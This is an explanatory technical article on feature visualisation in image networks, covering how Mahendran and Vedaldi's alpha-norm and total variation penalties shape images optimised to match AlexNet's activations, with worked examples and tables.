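# Total variation and alpha-norm penalties in optimising images to match a network's activations

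## What is being optimised, and why does it need a penalty?

Feature visualisation is the practice of making pictures that show what an artificial neural network responds to. In one family of methods, a researcher chooses a pattern of activity inside the network, then adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until the network produces that pattern. Without further restriction, the image tends to end up close to static. It matches the chosen activity well, but a person can make out very little in it. The usual remedy is a penalty, a term that depends only on the image and is small for images like those cameras produce. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) combines two penalties. The alpha-norm penalty keeps pixel values from becoming extreme, and the total variation penalty keeps neighbouring pixels similar.

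### Inside an image network

A convolutional network takes an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called its activations. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the results. Each filter produces one map of activations, called a channel. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

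Other operations sit between the convolutions. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative activation with zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window. The windows are spaced more than one position apart, so the output map is coarser than the input map. This is called subsampling, and a convolution does it too if its filter moves more than one position at a time. A layer's stride is the distance between neighbouring positions in its map, measured in pixels of the original image. Normalisation layers rescale each activation by the activity around it, which removes the effect of the image's overall contrast.

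Mahendran and Vedaldi's main test case was a copy of AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012 and trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its layers come in this order:

| Stage | Layers in order | Channels | Stride (pixels) | Width of image patch behind one unit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv1, relu1, pool1, norm1 | 96 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | conv2, relu2, pool2, norm2 | 256 | 8 | 51 |
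| 3 | conv3, relu3 | 384 | 16 | 99 |
| 4 | conv4, relu4 | 384 | 16 | 131 |
| 5 | conv5, relu5, pool5 | 256 | 16 | 163 |
| 6 | fc6, relu6 | 4,096 | – | whole image |
| 7 | fc7, relu7 | 4,096 | – | whole image |
| 8 | fc8 | 1,000 | – | whole image |

Strides and patch widths are given for the convolution that opens each stage. The pooling layers roughly double the stride for the layers that follow. The layers from fc6 onwards are fully connected, so each unit draws on the entire image. The 1,000 activations of fc8 are class scores, one per kind of object, and a final softmax converts them into probabilities. Later networks kept most of this plan but replaced AlexNet's type of normalisation with batch normalisation, as Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* notes.

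### The objective

Pick one layer and write Φ(x) for the vector of all its activations when the input is the image x. This vector is the representation of x at that layer. Write Φ0 for the target. The search looks for the image x* that minimises a sum of two terms:

x* = argmin over x of [ ℓ(Φ(x), Φ0) + R(x) ]

The fidelity loss ℓ measures how far the image's activation is from the target. R is the penalty, also called the "regulariser" or "prior", and it depends only on the image, not on the network. A multiplier sets the balance between the terms. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) put multipliers on the penalties. Their longer 2016 paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, instead puts a single multiplier on the fidelity loss, so a larger value means less regularisation.

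Two choices of ℓ cover most uses. In inversion the target comes from a real photograph x0, so that Φ0 = Φ(x0), and the loss is a normalised squared distance:

ℓ = ‖Φ(x) − Φ0‖² / ‖Φ0‖²

The loss is zero when the activations match exactly, and 1 for an image that leaves every unit of the layer at zero. Mahendran and Vedaldi want an image that differs from x0 but has the same representation, because the differences show which properties of the photograph don't affect the layer's activations. They therefore measure success by comparing activations rather than pixels.

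Activation maximisation starts from no photograph. Here Φ0 is a selector vector, with a one in the position of the unit of interest and zeros everywhere else, and the loss is a negative inner product:

ℓ = −⟨Φ(x), Φ0⟩ / Z

The inner product gives the activation of the selected unit, the minus sign means that minimising the loss maximises this activation, and the constant Z brings the result to a convenient scale. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this kind of objective to generate an image for each of several object classes, with the squared length of the image as the penalty. They maximised the raw class score rather than the softmax probability, because lowering the scores of the other classes is enough to raise the probability of "goose".

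The inversion loss cannot fall below zero, but a class score has no built-in upper limit. In a network without normalisation layers, scaling up the image's contrast also scales up the activations. Maximising the score then has no sensible answer unless pixel values are restrained in some way.

### Descending on pixels

The search uses ordinary gradient descent, but it updates the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step, the network computes Φ(x) for the current image x. In training, backpropagation uses the chain rule to find how each weight affects the error. Here it carries the derivative back to the input to find how each pixel affects the fidelity loss. The program adds the derivative of the penalty, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the combined loss, and repeats.

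Mahendran and Vedaldi ran about 300 such steps in 2016, which took a few seconds on an ordinary processor for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones. They started from random noise, so that anything in the result that is particular to x0 must have come through Φ0. Simonyan and colleagues started from the zero image and added the average training photograph to the result, because their network had learned from images with that average subtracted. (The 2016 paper describes them as starting from noise, but their own account is the one to trust.)

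The idea is much older than AlexNet. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, sent the error back to the inputs of a tiny text-to-speech network to recover spellings from sounds. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for continuous multilayer networks in general. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the name "activation maximization" in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They held the norm of the input constant and used no smoothness term.

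### Why the fidelity loss is not enough

Erhan and colleagues used networks that took digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of 12 by 12, and most of the nine random starts they tried for a unit led to roughly the same pattern. Results vary more in large classifiers. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised single units of AlexNet and two bigger networks from four starts each, the images differed in geometry and style even with the penalties in place. For example, one unit yielded four different versions of a vehicle's wheel.

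Suppose a layer has a single filter that adds two neighbouring pixels, and the target output is 10. The pairs (5, 5), (10, 0) and (1000, −990) all have zero fidelity loss. Gradient descent on this loss does not in general lead to the even pair, because the derivative is the same for both pixels and they move by equal amounts. If it starts at (3, −4), it ends at (8.5, 1.5), with the original difference of 7 intact. Noise in a direction that does not affect the layer therefore stays in the answer. Adding a penalty on the squared difference between the two pixels leads the search to (5, 5), where the fidelity loss in this case is still zero.

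AlexNet's input of 227 by 227 pixels holds 154,587 numbers, while fc8 holds 1,000, so around almost any image at least 153,587 independent directions of small change leave fc8 the same to first order. ReLU and max-pooling add ambiguities that this count misses. ReLU discards how far below zero a sum fell, and max-pooling discards the position of the maximum in its window and the smaller activations beside it. *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999) had already described inverting a trained network as an ill-posed problem, in which one output generally has infinitely many possible inputs.

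Training is meant to produce much of this ambiguity. A network that must give the same label to a fox in sun and a fox in shade benefits from mapping both to nearly the same activations. AlexNet is a discriminative network, meaning it learns to tell classes apart and doesn't need to model how images look. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such a network may discard much of the low-level image statistics because they aren't useful for the task. Minimising the fidelity loss cannot recover statistics that the layer has discarded.

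A blank start would nearly solve that problem, as in the two-pixel example, where a search from (0, 0) goes straight to (5, 5). In a real network, however, the derivative can itself lead towards noise. The network is trained on photographs, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. Elsewhere, Mahendran and Vedaldi write, networks of this kind are essentially "unspecified". Nothing in training stops the network's successive filters from responding strongly to a fine pixel-to-pixel pattern that no camera would record. Adversarial images are the best-known example. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a perturbation too faint for a person to notice can change the predicted class. Such perturbations are structured and high in frequency, meaning that they alternate over very short distances, and they are very unlikely to occur in natural images. Nothing keeps a search that follows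 only the derivative of the fidelity loss from producing them.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in 2015 by inverting the last layers of AlexNet with progressively larger weights on the total variation penalty. With the weight set much lower than they recommend for those layers, the inversions were still very accurate (at fc8 the weakest of three settings came closest to the target), but the images barely resembled natural ones. As the penalty shrank, random high-frequency content took over. They concluded that convolutional networks have "strong non-natural confounders", meaning images whose activations nearly equal those of a photograph, although no person would connect the two. The images they printed for this comparison all derive from one test picture, an abstract pattern, and resemblance was judged by eye, whereas the accuracy figures are averages over 100 photographs. This evidence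 is still enough to show that a low fidelity loss does not imply a readable image.

### Natural pre-images

A pre-image of Φ0 is any image that the network maps to Φ0. Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed looking only for natural pre-images, those that also belong to the set of natural images. This restriction restores some of the low-level regularity that the layer discarded. It also limits the search to the kind of inputs people use these networks on. Mahendran and Vedaldi consider a representation's behaviour on other inputs comparatively uninteresting, but someone who studies adversarial images cares about those excluded inputs. The unpenalised search is better for that purpose.

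Nobody can specify exactly which images are natural, and modelling them is a hard research problem. The penalty therefore replaces a yes-or-no test with a score that is quick to compute, has a derivative at nearly every image, and is low for photographs and high for static. The alpha-norm and total variation penalties encode little more than two properties that photographs share and static lacks: limited pixel values and mostly gentle changes between neighbouring pixels. These describe photographs so loosely that a uniform grey rectangle gets the lowest possible score on both penalties, and only the fidelity loss keeps the search from ending there.

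Adding the two terms together has a drawback that Lu and colleagues had identified in an older penalty, which pulled the input towards a chosen reference point. They objected that the minimum of the sum is not a true inversion unless the reference point itself produces the target output. They preferred to impose the target output as a strict constraint and minimise the other term subject to it, though they said this took more memory and time. The objection also applies to natural-image penalties. The grey rectangle that minimises these penalties does not produce Φ0, so a penalised inversion will usually stop somewhat short of its target, by an amount that depends on the penalty's shape and weight.

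## What does a penalty on pixel values do, and why the exponent six?

The simplest penalties depend only on how large each pixel value is. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squares in 2013, and Mahendran and Vedaldi then replaced the square with a sixth power. Both penalties keep pixel values within bounds, but they spread contrast over the picture differently. Neither favours a smooth image over a rough one.

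### The squared norm

To picture a class c, Simonyan and colleagues searched for

x* = argmax over x of [ S_c(x) − λ‖x‖² ]

S_c(x) is the raw class score, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is a positive weight. The search starts at x = 0, which represents the average training photograph, so ‖x‖² measures how far an image departs from that average.

Their reason for avoiding the softmax probability, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), is visible in its derivative with respect to the pixels:

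∇P_c = P_c · (∇S_c − Σ P_k ∇S_k)

Because of the subtracted sum, a search can improve the objective by lowering the other classes' scores. Simonyan and colleagues also tried this objective, found the results "not visually prominent", and took that as confirmation.

Their observation fits another explanation equally well. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, also reports better images from raw scores, but suggests that softmax may be harder to optimise through. The formula shows how this could happen. If a network is undecided among 1,000 classes, P_c is about 0.001 and shrinks the derivative a thousandfold, and as P_c approaches 1, the bracket goes to zero. Maximising the logarithm of P_c removes the small factor in front, but the article reports that this worked no better than maximising P_c, which mildly supports the original explanation.

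The penalty is hard to judge from the 2013 paper, which has no total variation term, gives no value for λ and does not measure image quality. The evidence is a set of pictures for several classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, said the pictures had some recognisable features, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, called the pictures "slightly discernible".

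### A linear score

A case simple enough to solve by hand shows what the squared norm does. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per pixel. The derivative of S(x) − λ‖x‖² is w − 2λx, which is zero at

x* = w / (2λ)

Doubling λ halves every pixel value. The optimal image x* is always the weight pattern w at higher or lower contrast, so it looks like static if w does. A viewer that stretches each picture to full contrast would display the same picture for every λ.

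The route to the optimum follows the same pattern. Starting from zero with step size η, gradient ascent reaches

x_t = (w / 2λ) · [1 − (1 − 2ηλ)^t]

after t steps, which is again a multiple of w. With no penalty at all it reaches tηw. In the linear case, then, stopping an unpenalised search early produces the same picture as adding the penalty.

The penalty makes a visible difference if the search starts from noise. The starting image x_0 then contributes an extra term, (1 − 2ηλ)^t x_0, which shrinks with each step. Without the penalty, this term stays the same size, as the difference between the two pixels did in the earlier example with a summing filter. Simonyan and colleagues started from the zero image, so they had no noise to remove.

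### What carries over to a deep network

At an optimum x* of the penalised class score, the derivative of the unpenalised score equals 2λx*. The image x* is therefore proportional to this derivative in a deep network as well, but the derivative now depends on x*, and λ could in principle change the image's pattern.

Whether an optimum keeps its pattern when λ changes depends on the network's layers. Convolution, ReLU and max-pooling all double their output when their input doubles, if they have no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. In a network made only of such layers, replacing x by 2x and λ by λ/2 doubles the entire objective, so every optimum keeps its pattern, just as in the linear case.

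Real networks have biases, and many have normalisation layers. Biases make the set of active ReLUs depend on the image's contrast, so the derivative changes as contrast grows. A very large λ keeps the image so close to the average photograph that the derivative barely changes during optimisation, and the result is a faint copy of the derivative at that photograph. A smaller λ lets the image move further from the average, so that units in the deeper layers can respond to shapes that have already begun to form. λ may therefore affect the pattern in a real network, even though it doesn't in the linear case. Any such effect comes from the network, because the squared norm penalises all patterns with the same total energy equally.

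Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. Because Simonyan and colleagues had reported no confidence values, Nguyen and colleagues replicated their method with some changes. They started from the average photograph plus a little noise and maximised the softmax probability until the network was 99.99% confident of the class. The images were mostly unrecognisable, and adding regularisation made them more recognisable at slightly lower confidence. Pure contrast scaling would not do that, although the noisy start may account for part of the gain, and recognisability was again judged by eye.

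Yosinski and colleagues tested the penalty in a form that programmers often find more convenient. After each step up the derivative of a unit's activation a, they multiplied the image by a number slightly below one:

x ← (1 − θ) · (x + η∇a)

Subtracting the derivative of the squared norm has nearly the same effect, with θ corresponding to 2ηλ. They increased θ from zero with no other regulariser and found that too strong a decay makes the optimisation fail, probably because it keeps the image close to its starting point. Under the update rule, if the derivative stays constant, the image settles at η∇a · (1 − θ)/θ, which is 2.3 steps' worth of change for θ = 0.3 and almost 10,000 for θ = 0.0001.

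They then drew 300 random combinations of decay, blurring and two rules that set unimportant pixels to zero, and picked four that complemented each other. Two of these have no decay and one has θ = 0.3. The one they considered best blurs the image every fourth step and has θ = 0.0001, which is so weak that a pixel with zero derivative would take about 6,900 steps to halve. They chose by eye, but the result suggests that the squared norm adds little once another method removes the roughness. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) likewise judges that this norm alone does not give good enough images.

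### From the second power to the sixth

Mahendran and Vedaldi generalised the squared norm in 2015 by making the exponent adjustable. Their alpha-norm penalty is

R_α(x) = Σ |x_i|^α

where x is again the image with the mean subtracted, and i runs over every colour value of every pixel. With α = 2 this is the penalty of 2013. They set α = 6 so that pixel values would stay within a target interval instead of diverging.

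Let B be the edge of that interval. Doubling a pixel value from B to 2B multiplies its penalty by 4 with α = 2 and by 64 with α = 6. Halving the value from B to B/2 divides the penalty by the same factors. The sixth power is close to flat inside the interval and rises steeply outside it, so it acts as a soft bound on the range. The squared norm has no such bound and pulls every pixel towards the average in proportion to its distance from it.

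The linear case can be solved for any exponent above one. Setting the derivative of w·x − λR_α(x) to zero gives

|x_i| = ( |w_i| / (αλ) )^(1/(α−1))

and each x_i takes the sign of w_i. For α = 6 the optimum goes with the fifth root of the gradient w_i. If one pixel's gradient is 32 times another's, the squared norm makes the first pixel 32 times as strong, and the sixth power makes it only twice as strong. The table extends the comparison to an exponent of four and to a hard limit, which the sixth power approaches as the exponent grows.

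| Penalty | Cost at B/2, relative to B | Cost at 2B, relative to B | Pixel values when gradients are 32 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 32 to 1 |
| α = 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 3.2 to 1 |
| α = 6 | 1/64 | 64 | 2 to 1 |
| Hard limit at B | 0 | not allowed | 1 to 1 |

This compression keeps a few pixels with exceptionally large gradients from dominating the picture. Yosinski and colleagues recommend the squared norm for the same purpose, but in the linear case it leaves those pixels exactly as extreme, relative to the others, as they are in the gradient.

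The sixth power also makes the contrast less sensitive to the weight λ. Multiplying λ by 32 divides all pixel values by 32 under the squared norm but only halves them under the sixth power. This is useful when a single weight has to give acceptable contrast for many layers, because the size of the gradient differs between layers.

For inversion, the most important property of the sixth-power penalty is probably that it is nearly flat for pixel values well inside the limit. At a third of the limit, the squared norm's gradient is still a third of its value at the limit, while the sixth power's gradient is only 1/243 of its value there. An image of ordinary contrast can therefore match its target with almost no interference from the penalty.

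The same flatness also lets weak gradients produce unwanted visible marks. A pixel whose gradient is a thousandth of the largest still reaches a quarter of the largest pixel value. Yosinski and colleagues noted that the derivative is rarely zero even at pixels unrelated to the main object, and that these pixels also drift into some pattern. They countered this by setting weak pixels to zero, whereas the sixth-power penalty would amplify the drift.

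The sixth power is also worse than the squared norm at removing faint noise left over from the starting image. The squared norm removes the same fraction of the noise at every step, however faint it is. Under the sixth power, noise at a tenth of the limit fades 10,000 times more slowly, in relative terms, than noise at the limit. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise, and their alpha-norm will not remove the part that lies well inside the interval and doesn't change the layer's activations. They leave that to the total variation term.

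None of this shows that the exponent has to be six. Mahendran and Vedaldi ask only for "a relatively large exponent" and do not compare six with four or eight. The argument for six rests on the shape of the penalty, and their 2015 error figures do not show how much the alpha-norm contributes. They kept its weight fixed and varied only the weight on total variation.

### Why the range needs a bound

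In a network without normalisation layers, the class score rises roughly in proportion to the image's contrast. A penalty with an exponent greater than one eventually outgrows the score, so the best contrast is finite. With an exponent of exactly one, the score and penalty would grow at the same rate, and the best contrast could be zero or unlimited depending on λ. The squared norm is therefore enough to keep activation maximisation from diverging, and the reasons for raising the exponent to six concern how the contrast is distributed.

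Normalisation layers create a different difficulty because they divide out contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that rescaling the image therefore has no effect on the output. The fidelity loss is the same at every contrast, so the search can drift to pixel values that no image file could hold.

The first few layers respond to contrast because training has adjusted their biases to the range of ordinary photographs, as Mahendran and Vedaldi noted in 2015. If contrast had no effect on the activations, any norm penalty would shrink the picture towards the average photograph, since a fainter copy would match the target equally well with a smaller penalty. The biases provide only weak information about contrast, but the sixth-power penalty is nearly flat inside the interval, so even this information can determine the contrast.

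### The 2016 revision

The 2015 penalty sums the sixth powers of a pixel's red, green and blue values, which makes it favour some colours over others. For example, two pixels can both lie at a distance of 80 from the average colour. One differs by 80 in red alone, and the other by about 46 in each of the three channels, which makes it lighter or darker without changing its hue much. The sum of sixth powers is nine times as large for the first pixel. With squares the two sums would be equal, so the bias is a side effect of the higher exponent.

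Mahendran and Vedaldi removed it in 2016 by first computing the length of each pixel's RGB vector and then raising that length to the sixth power:

N_α(x) = (1/HW) Σ ( ‖x_p‖ / B )^α

H and W are the height and width of the image, p runs over the pixels, and ‖x_p‖ is the square root of the sum of the three squared colour values. They set B = 80, the typical length of such a vector, so that N_α is near 1 for an image of ordinary contrast. They claim only that the earlier norm "might slightly bias" the colours, and they report no measurement of the difference.

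The revision also sets a hard limit of 2B, or 160, on the length of each pixel's RGB vector, and the program projects the image back into the permitted range after every step. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that without the soft penalty, pixels still tend to saturate, meaning that they reach the limit and stay there.

The linear case shows why. If the only rule is that no pixel's magnitude may exceed the limit, the score is highest when every pixel with a nonzero gradient sits exactly at the limit, with the same sign as its gradient. Pixels that hardly affect the score end up as strong as those that affect it most, so the image shows the direction of each pixel's influence but not its size.

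The soft penalty prevents this because a pixel at 160 adds 64 times as much to it as a pixel at 80. If one pixel in 64 were at the hard limit and all others were zero, N_α would already equal 1, the value for an image whose pixels all have typical strength. The sixth power also makes the penalty steep, so the hard limit clips the values first to keep the derivative manageable. Without clipping, the derivative at four times B would be 1,024 times its value at B, and a single step could move such a pixel far across the range.

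Taken literally, the formula's limit of 160 on a pixel's length rules out the brightest whites and the deepest blacks. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi gave the natural range as −128 to 128 in each channel, and a pixel at 128 in all three has a length of about 222. The pseudocode in the same paper instead describes a projection onto the interval from −160 to 160, which would allow these extremes if the program applies it to each channel separately.

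Even with both bounds in place, colour strength varied between networks. VGG-VD-16, which is much deeper than AlexNet and has no normalisation layers, gave "much more saturated" colours when Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised units in its convolutional layers, but "washed out" colours when they maximised its class scores. They attribute both results to the missing normalisation layers. One cause could have opposite effects at different depths, but they don't explain how, and they did not test a version of the network with normalisation added.

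### No comparison between neighbours

The squared norm and the alpha-norm of a mean-subtracted image don't depend on how its pixels are arranged, because each is a sum over pixels and the order of the terms doesn't matter. Moving a photograph's pixels to random positions turns it into static but leaves both norms unchanged. Changing the sign of any pixel also leaves them unchanged, so a flat image in which every pixel is slightly brighter than average receives the same penalty as a checkerboard whose pixels are alternately brighter and darker than average by the same amount.

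The penalty can also be treated as a probability model in which an image's probability falls exponentially as its penalty rises. With the squared norm, pixels vary independently around the average photograph, so an image drawn at random looks like noise. With the sixth power, it still looks like noise, but its values are spread more evenly over the permitted range.

In a search, the arrangement of the pixels therefore has to come from the network. If a filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour and the target output is 10, the pair with the smallest norm is (5, −5), whether the exponent is two or six. Repeated across an image, this pair makes stripes one pixel wide. For the earlier filter that added two pixels, the pair with the smallest norm is (5, 5) only because that filter weights both pixels equally.

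The derivatives of real networks contain a lot of fine alternation, which the norm penalties let through. *Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of it to strided convolutions and pooling, each of which creates a checkerboard pattern in the derivative during backpropagation. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. They measured an average activation of 90 for the five first-layer edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. For fine detail to affect the next layer despite these weaker activations, its connections may need larger weights, and backpropagation would multiply the derivative by those same weights.

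The combinations Yosinski and colleagues chose fit this account. High-frequency patterns appear in the images made with strong decay (θ = 0.3) and no blurring. Images from their preferred combination, which has almost no decay and the strongest blur, show lower frequencies. Each combination differs from the others in more than one setting, so this is not a controlled test of the norm penalty, but the results agree with what the formulas predict. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the priors in earlier work "may simply have been too weak".

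Later methods have kept the squared norm in a minor role, alongside a term that compares neighbouring pixels. *VITAL* (2025) builds its images mainly by matching the distribution of a network's activations to the distribution for real photographs. When it visualises units in intermediate layers, it adds an L2 penalty and a total variation penalty, each with a weight of 0.000003. Their stated purpose is to reduce remaining noise and small artefacts.

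## What does total variation do, and why raise its exponent from one to two?

Total variation adds up how much an image changes from each pixel to the next. Unlike the alpha-norm, it depends on how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling a photograph's pixels raises it many times over. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi took the measure from image restoration and made its exponent adjustable. With the standard exponent of one, their reconstructed images contained spikes, which are isolated pixels far brighter or darker than their surroundings. An exponent of two removed the spikes but blurred the edges, and they adopted it as their default.

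### The formula

For a continuous image f on a region Ω, with u as the horizontal and v as the vertical coordinate, the penalty is

R(f) = ∫_Ω [ (∂f/∂u)² + (∂f/∂v)² ]^(β/2) du dv

The square root of the bracket is the length of the local gradient, which measures how steeply brightness changes at that point. The formula raises this length to the power β, so β = 1 gives total variation itself.

A digital image has no derivatives, so differences between neighbouring pixels take their place:

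R(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^(β/2)

Total variation compares each pixel only with the pixel to its right and the pixel below it, so the differences are called forward differences. If those two pixels are brighter by 3 and 4, the local gradient has length 5. The pixel then adds 5 to the penalty when the exponent β is 1, and 25 when β is 2.

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi also divided the sum by HWV^β, where H and W are the image's height and width and V is a typical gradient length. They set V to about 12, on a scale where a typical pixel's colour vector has length 80. This division makes an ordinary image score near 1 whatever the exponent.

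Both papers compute the penalty for red, green and blue separately and add the results. With β = 1, this penalises some colour changes more than others of the same size. An edge where red alone changes by 80 adds 80 to the penalty per pixel of its length, while an equally large colour change, with all three channels changing by about 46, adds 139. With β = 2, both edges add 6,400 per pixel. Raising the exponent therefore removes a colour bias from total variation, although it introduced one in the alpha-norm.

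### Keeping edges while removing noise

Rudin, Fatemi and Osher (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, introduced total variation as a way to clean noisy images. The task has the same two-part form as inversion, except that the target is the noisy picture g itself:

minimise over u: λF(u) + ½ ∫ |u − g|²

In *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009) compare penalties for removing noise from an image of a white square on a dark background. Penalising the squared norm of the image leaves the noise in place. Penalising the squared gradient removes the noise but blurs the square's outline. The solution cannot contain a true jump along a line, because the squared-gradient penalty for such an image is infinite.

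Total variation allows jumps, as Chambolle and colleagues show with a one-dimensional signal g that is 0 on the left half of the interval from 0 to 1 and 1 on the right half. They minimise λ∫|u′| + ∫|u − g|², and for λ below ½ the solution u is λ on the left half and 1 − λ on the right. With λ = 0.1, the step runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so it loses a fifth of its height but stays equally sharp and in the same place. If ∫|u′|² replaces ∫|u′|, the solution on a long line is a gradual rise whose width grows with √λ.

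The same difference appears if an edge of height 1 is spread evenly over n pixel steps. Each step then has height 1/n, and the total cost is

n · (1/n)^β = n^(1−β)

If an edge of height 1 is spread over n equal steps, its total penalty is n^(1−β). For β = 1 this is always 1, so a sharp edge and a gradual one are penalised equally and the choice between them depends on the fidelity loss. An exponent above one blurs edges. For β = 2, the penalty is 1/n, so spreading the edge over 16 steps cuts it to a sixteenth. An exponent below one sharpens edges, because spreading them increases the penalty. For β = 0.5, it is √n, which is four times as large over the same 16 steps.

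The penalty on a difference d between two pixels pulls them together with a strength given by its derivative, β·|d|^(β−1). With β = 2 the pull is 2|d|, which fades as the pixels become similar, so differences shrink without quite disappearing. With β = 1 the pull is equally strong however small the difference, so it can close small differences completely. This is why total variation proper tends to produce patches of constant colour separated by jumps.

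Setting β = 1 also makes ordinary gradient descent awkward, because the derivative is undefined where two neighbours are equal, and near that point a step of fixed size can overshoot. Chen, Ranftl and Pock (2014), in *A bi-level view of inpainting*, avoid the problem by adding a small constant ε² inside the square root. The penalty then behaves like a quadratic for gradients well below ε and like total variation for those well above it. Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula omits this constant, which is unnecessary when β = 2.

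### Where the spikes come from

The denoising results seem to favour β = 1, but in denoising the fidelity term compares the solution with the noisy image at every pixel. A network layer retains much less information about position. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the spikes when they inverted AlexNet's norm1 layer, where pooling has already reduced the map to one position for every eight pixels in each direction. They attribute the spikes to this subsampling.

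Their explanation comes from image interpolation, in which a program is given the values at scattered points and fills in the rest. Suppose the activations fix the image's brightness at certain sample points. Along any path between two samples, total variation depends only on the overall change in brightness, provided the brightness changes in only one direction, as in the example of the edge. Total variation therefore penalises an abrupt drop right beside a sample no more than a gentle slope.

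In two dimensions, the abrupt drop has a lower total variation than a gradual one. Chambolle and colleagues show that the total variation of a flat shape of height 1 equals the length of its outline. A disc with a radius of 10 pixels has a total variation of about 63, and one with a radius of 1 pixel has about 6.3. If the network needs brightness only at one point, raising the smallest possible area around that point gives the lowest total variation.

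A cone of height 1 and radius r makes it possible to compare exponents. Its gradient has length 1/r over an area of πr², so it costs

πr² · (1/r)^β = πr^(2−β)

With an exponent of one, the penalty for an edge doesn't depend on its width. For a round peak, this happens at an exponent of two, because a wider peak has a gentler slope but extends further in both directions. The table shows the factor by which the penalty changes when an edge or a peak becomes 16 times as wide.

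| Exponent β | Cost of a straight edge | Cost of a round peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 64 |
| 1 | unchanged | × 16 |
| 1.5 | ÷ 4 | × 4 |
| 2 | ÷ 16 | unchanged |

Every exponent in the table that keeps edges sharp also penalises narrow peaks less than wide ones. Between one and two, the penalty already blurs edges but is still lower for a narrower cone than for a wider one. This calculation gives a reason to raise the exponent all the way to two. It is not in either of Mahendran and Vedaldi's papers, where they say only that an exponent above one penalises large gradients and so distributes changes over regions.

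The peak shape with the lowest penalty depends on the exponent β, and it is not always a cone. Suppose the image must equal 1 within half a pixel of a sample and 0 at a distance of 8 pixels. With β = 1, the image with the lowest penalty drops to zero immediately outside the sample. At a distance of 2 pixels, the lowest-penalty image has fallen to one fifth with β = 1.5 and to one half with β = 2. The quadratic penalty still leaves a pointed top at the sample, but the broad slope around it makes the point much less conspicuous.

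### One pixel on a grid

A peak in a real image can't be narrower than one pixel, which changes the comparison somewhat. For example, an image might be black (0) everywhere except at one pixel, which the fidelity loss holds at 1. The search can leave that pixel's four direct neighbours at 0 or raise them to ¼ to soften the transition.

For the lone pixel, three terms of the sum are not zero. The pixel itself differs by 1 from the pixels to its right and below, which gives a gradient of length √2. The pixels to its left and above each contribute a gradient of length 1, so the total is 2 + 2^(β/2). With the neighbours raised, ten terms are not zero, but most of them are small. The penalties in the table below are illustrative values calculated from the formula, not results from the papers. The last column describes the pictures that Mahendran and Vedaldi printed in 2016 of a spoonbill photograph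 inverted from AlexNet's relu3 layer.

| Exponent β | Lone pixel | Neighbours at ¼ | Inversion from relu3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.19 | 6.59 | not shown |
| 1 | 3.41 | 4.70 | spikes |
| 1.5 | 3.68 | 3.63 | no spikes, blurrier |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | no spikes, blurrier |

With β = 1 the spike has a clearly lower penalty than the softened version, and with β = 2 the softened version's penalty is lower by a quarter. The two nearly tie at β = 1.5 partly because the neighbours were set to ¼, which is the best value for β = 2. The best value for β = 1.5 is about ⅛, which lowers the penalty to 3.44. An exponent of 1.5 therefore softens the spike, though less than an exponent of two. This agrees with the pictures, where 1.5 was enough to remove visible spikes.

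The penalty on a lone pixel also depends on its value h, and equals (2 + 2^(β/2)) · h^β. For β = 1, the gradient with respect to h is 3.41 at every height, so once the fidelity loss is strong enough to raise the pixel at all, the penalty doesn't resist further increases any more strongly. For β = 2, the gradient is 8h, so the resistance grows as the pixel moves further from the background.

The pictures support the choice of exponent better than they support the explanation that subsampling causes the spikes. In the 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi show one detail from norm1 for β = 1 and β = 2, and the later comparison also uses a single photograph. They state that the spikes sit at the sample locations, but they don't count the spikes or measure their positions. They also don't compare inversions from layers before and after pooling, which would test the explanation.

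The interpolation explanation is also a simplification, because the target activation fixes weighted sums over overlapping patches of the image rather than the values of single pixels. Spikes could still arise if some pixels in a patch have much more influence than others. The checkerboard pattern that *Feature Visualization* found in the derivatives of strided and pooling layers may also contribute, since it too singles out regularly spaced pixels. A penalty with β = 2 would suppress spikes from either cause.

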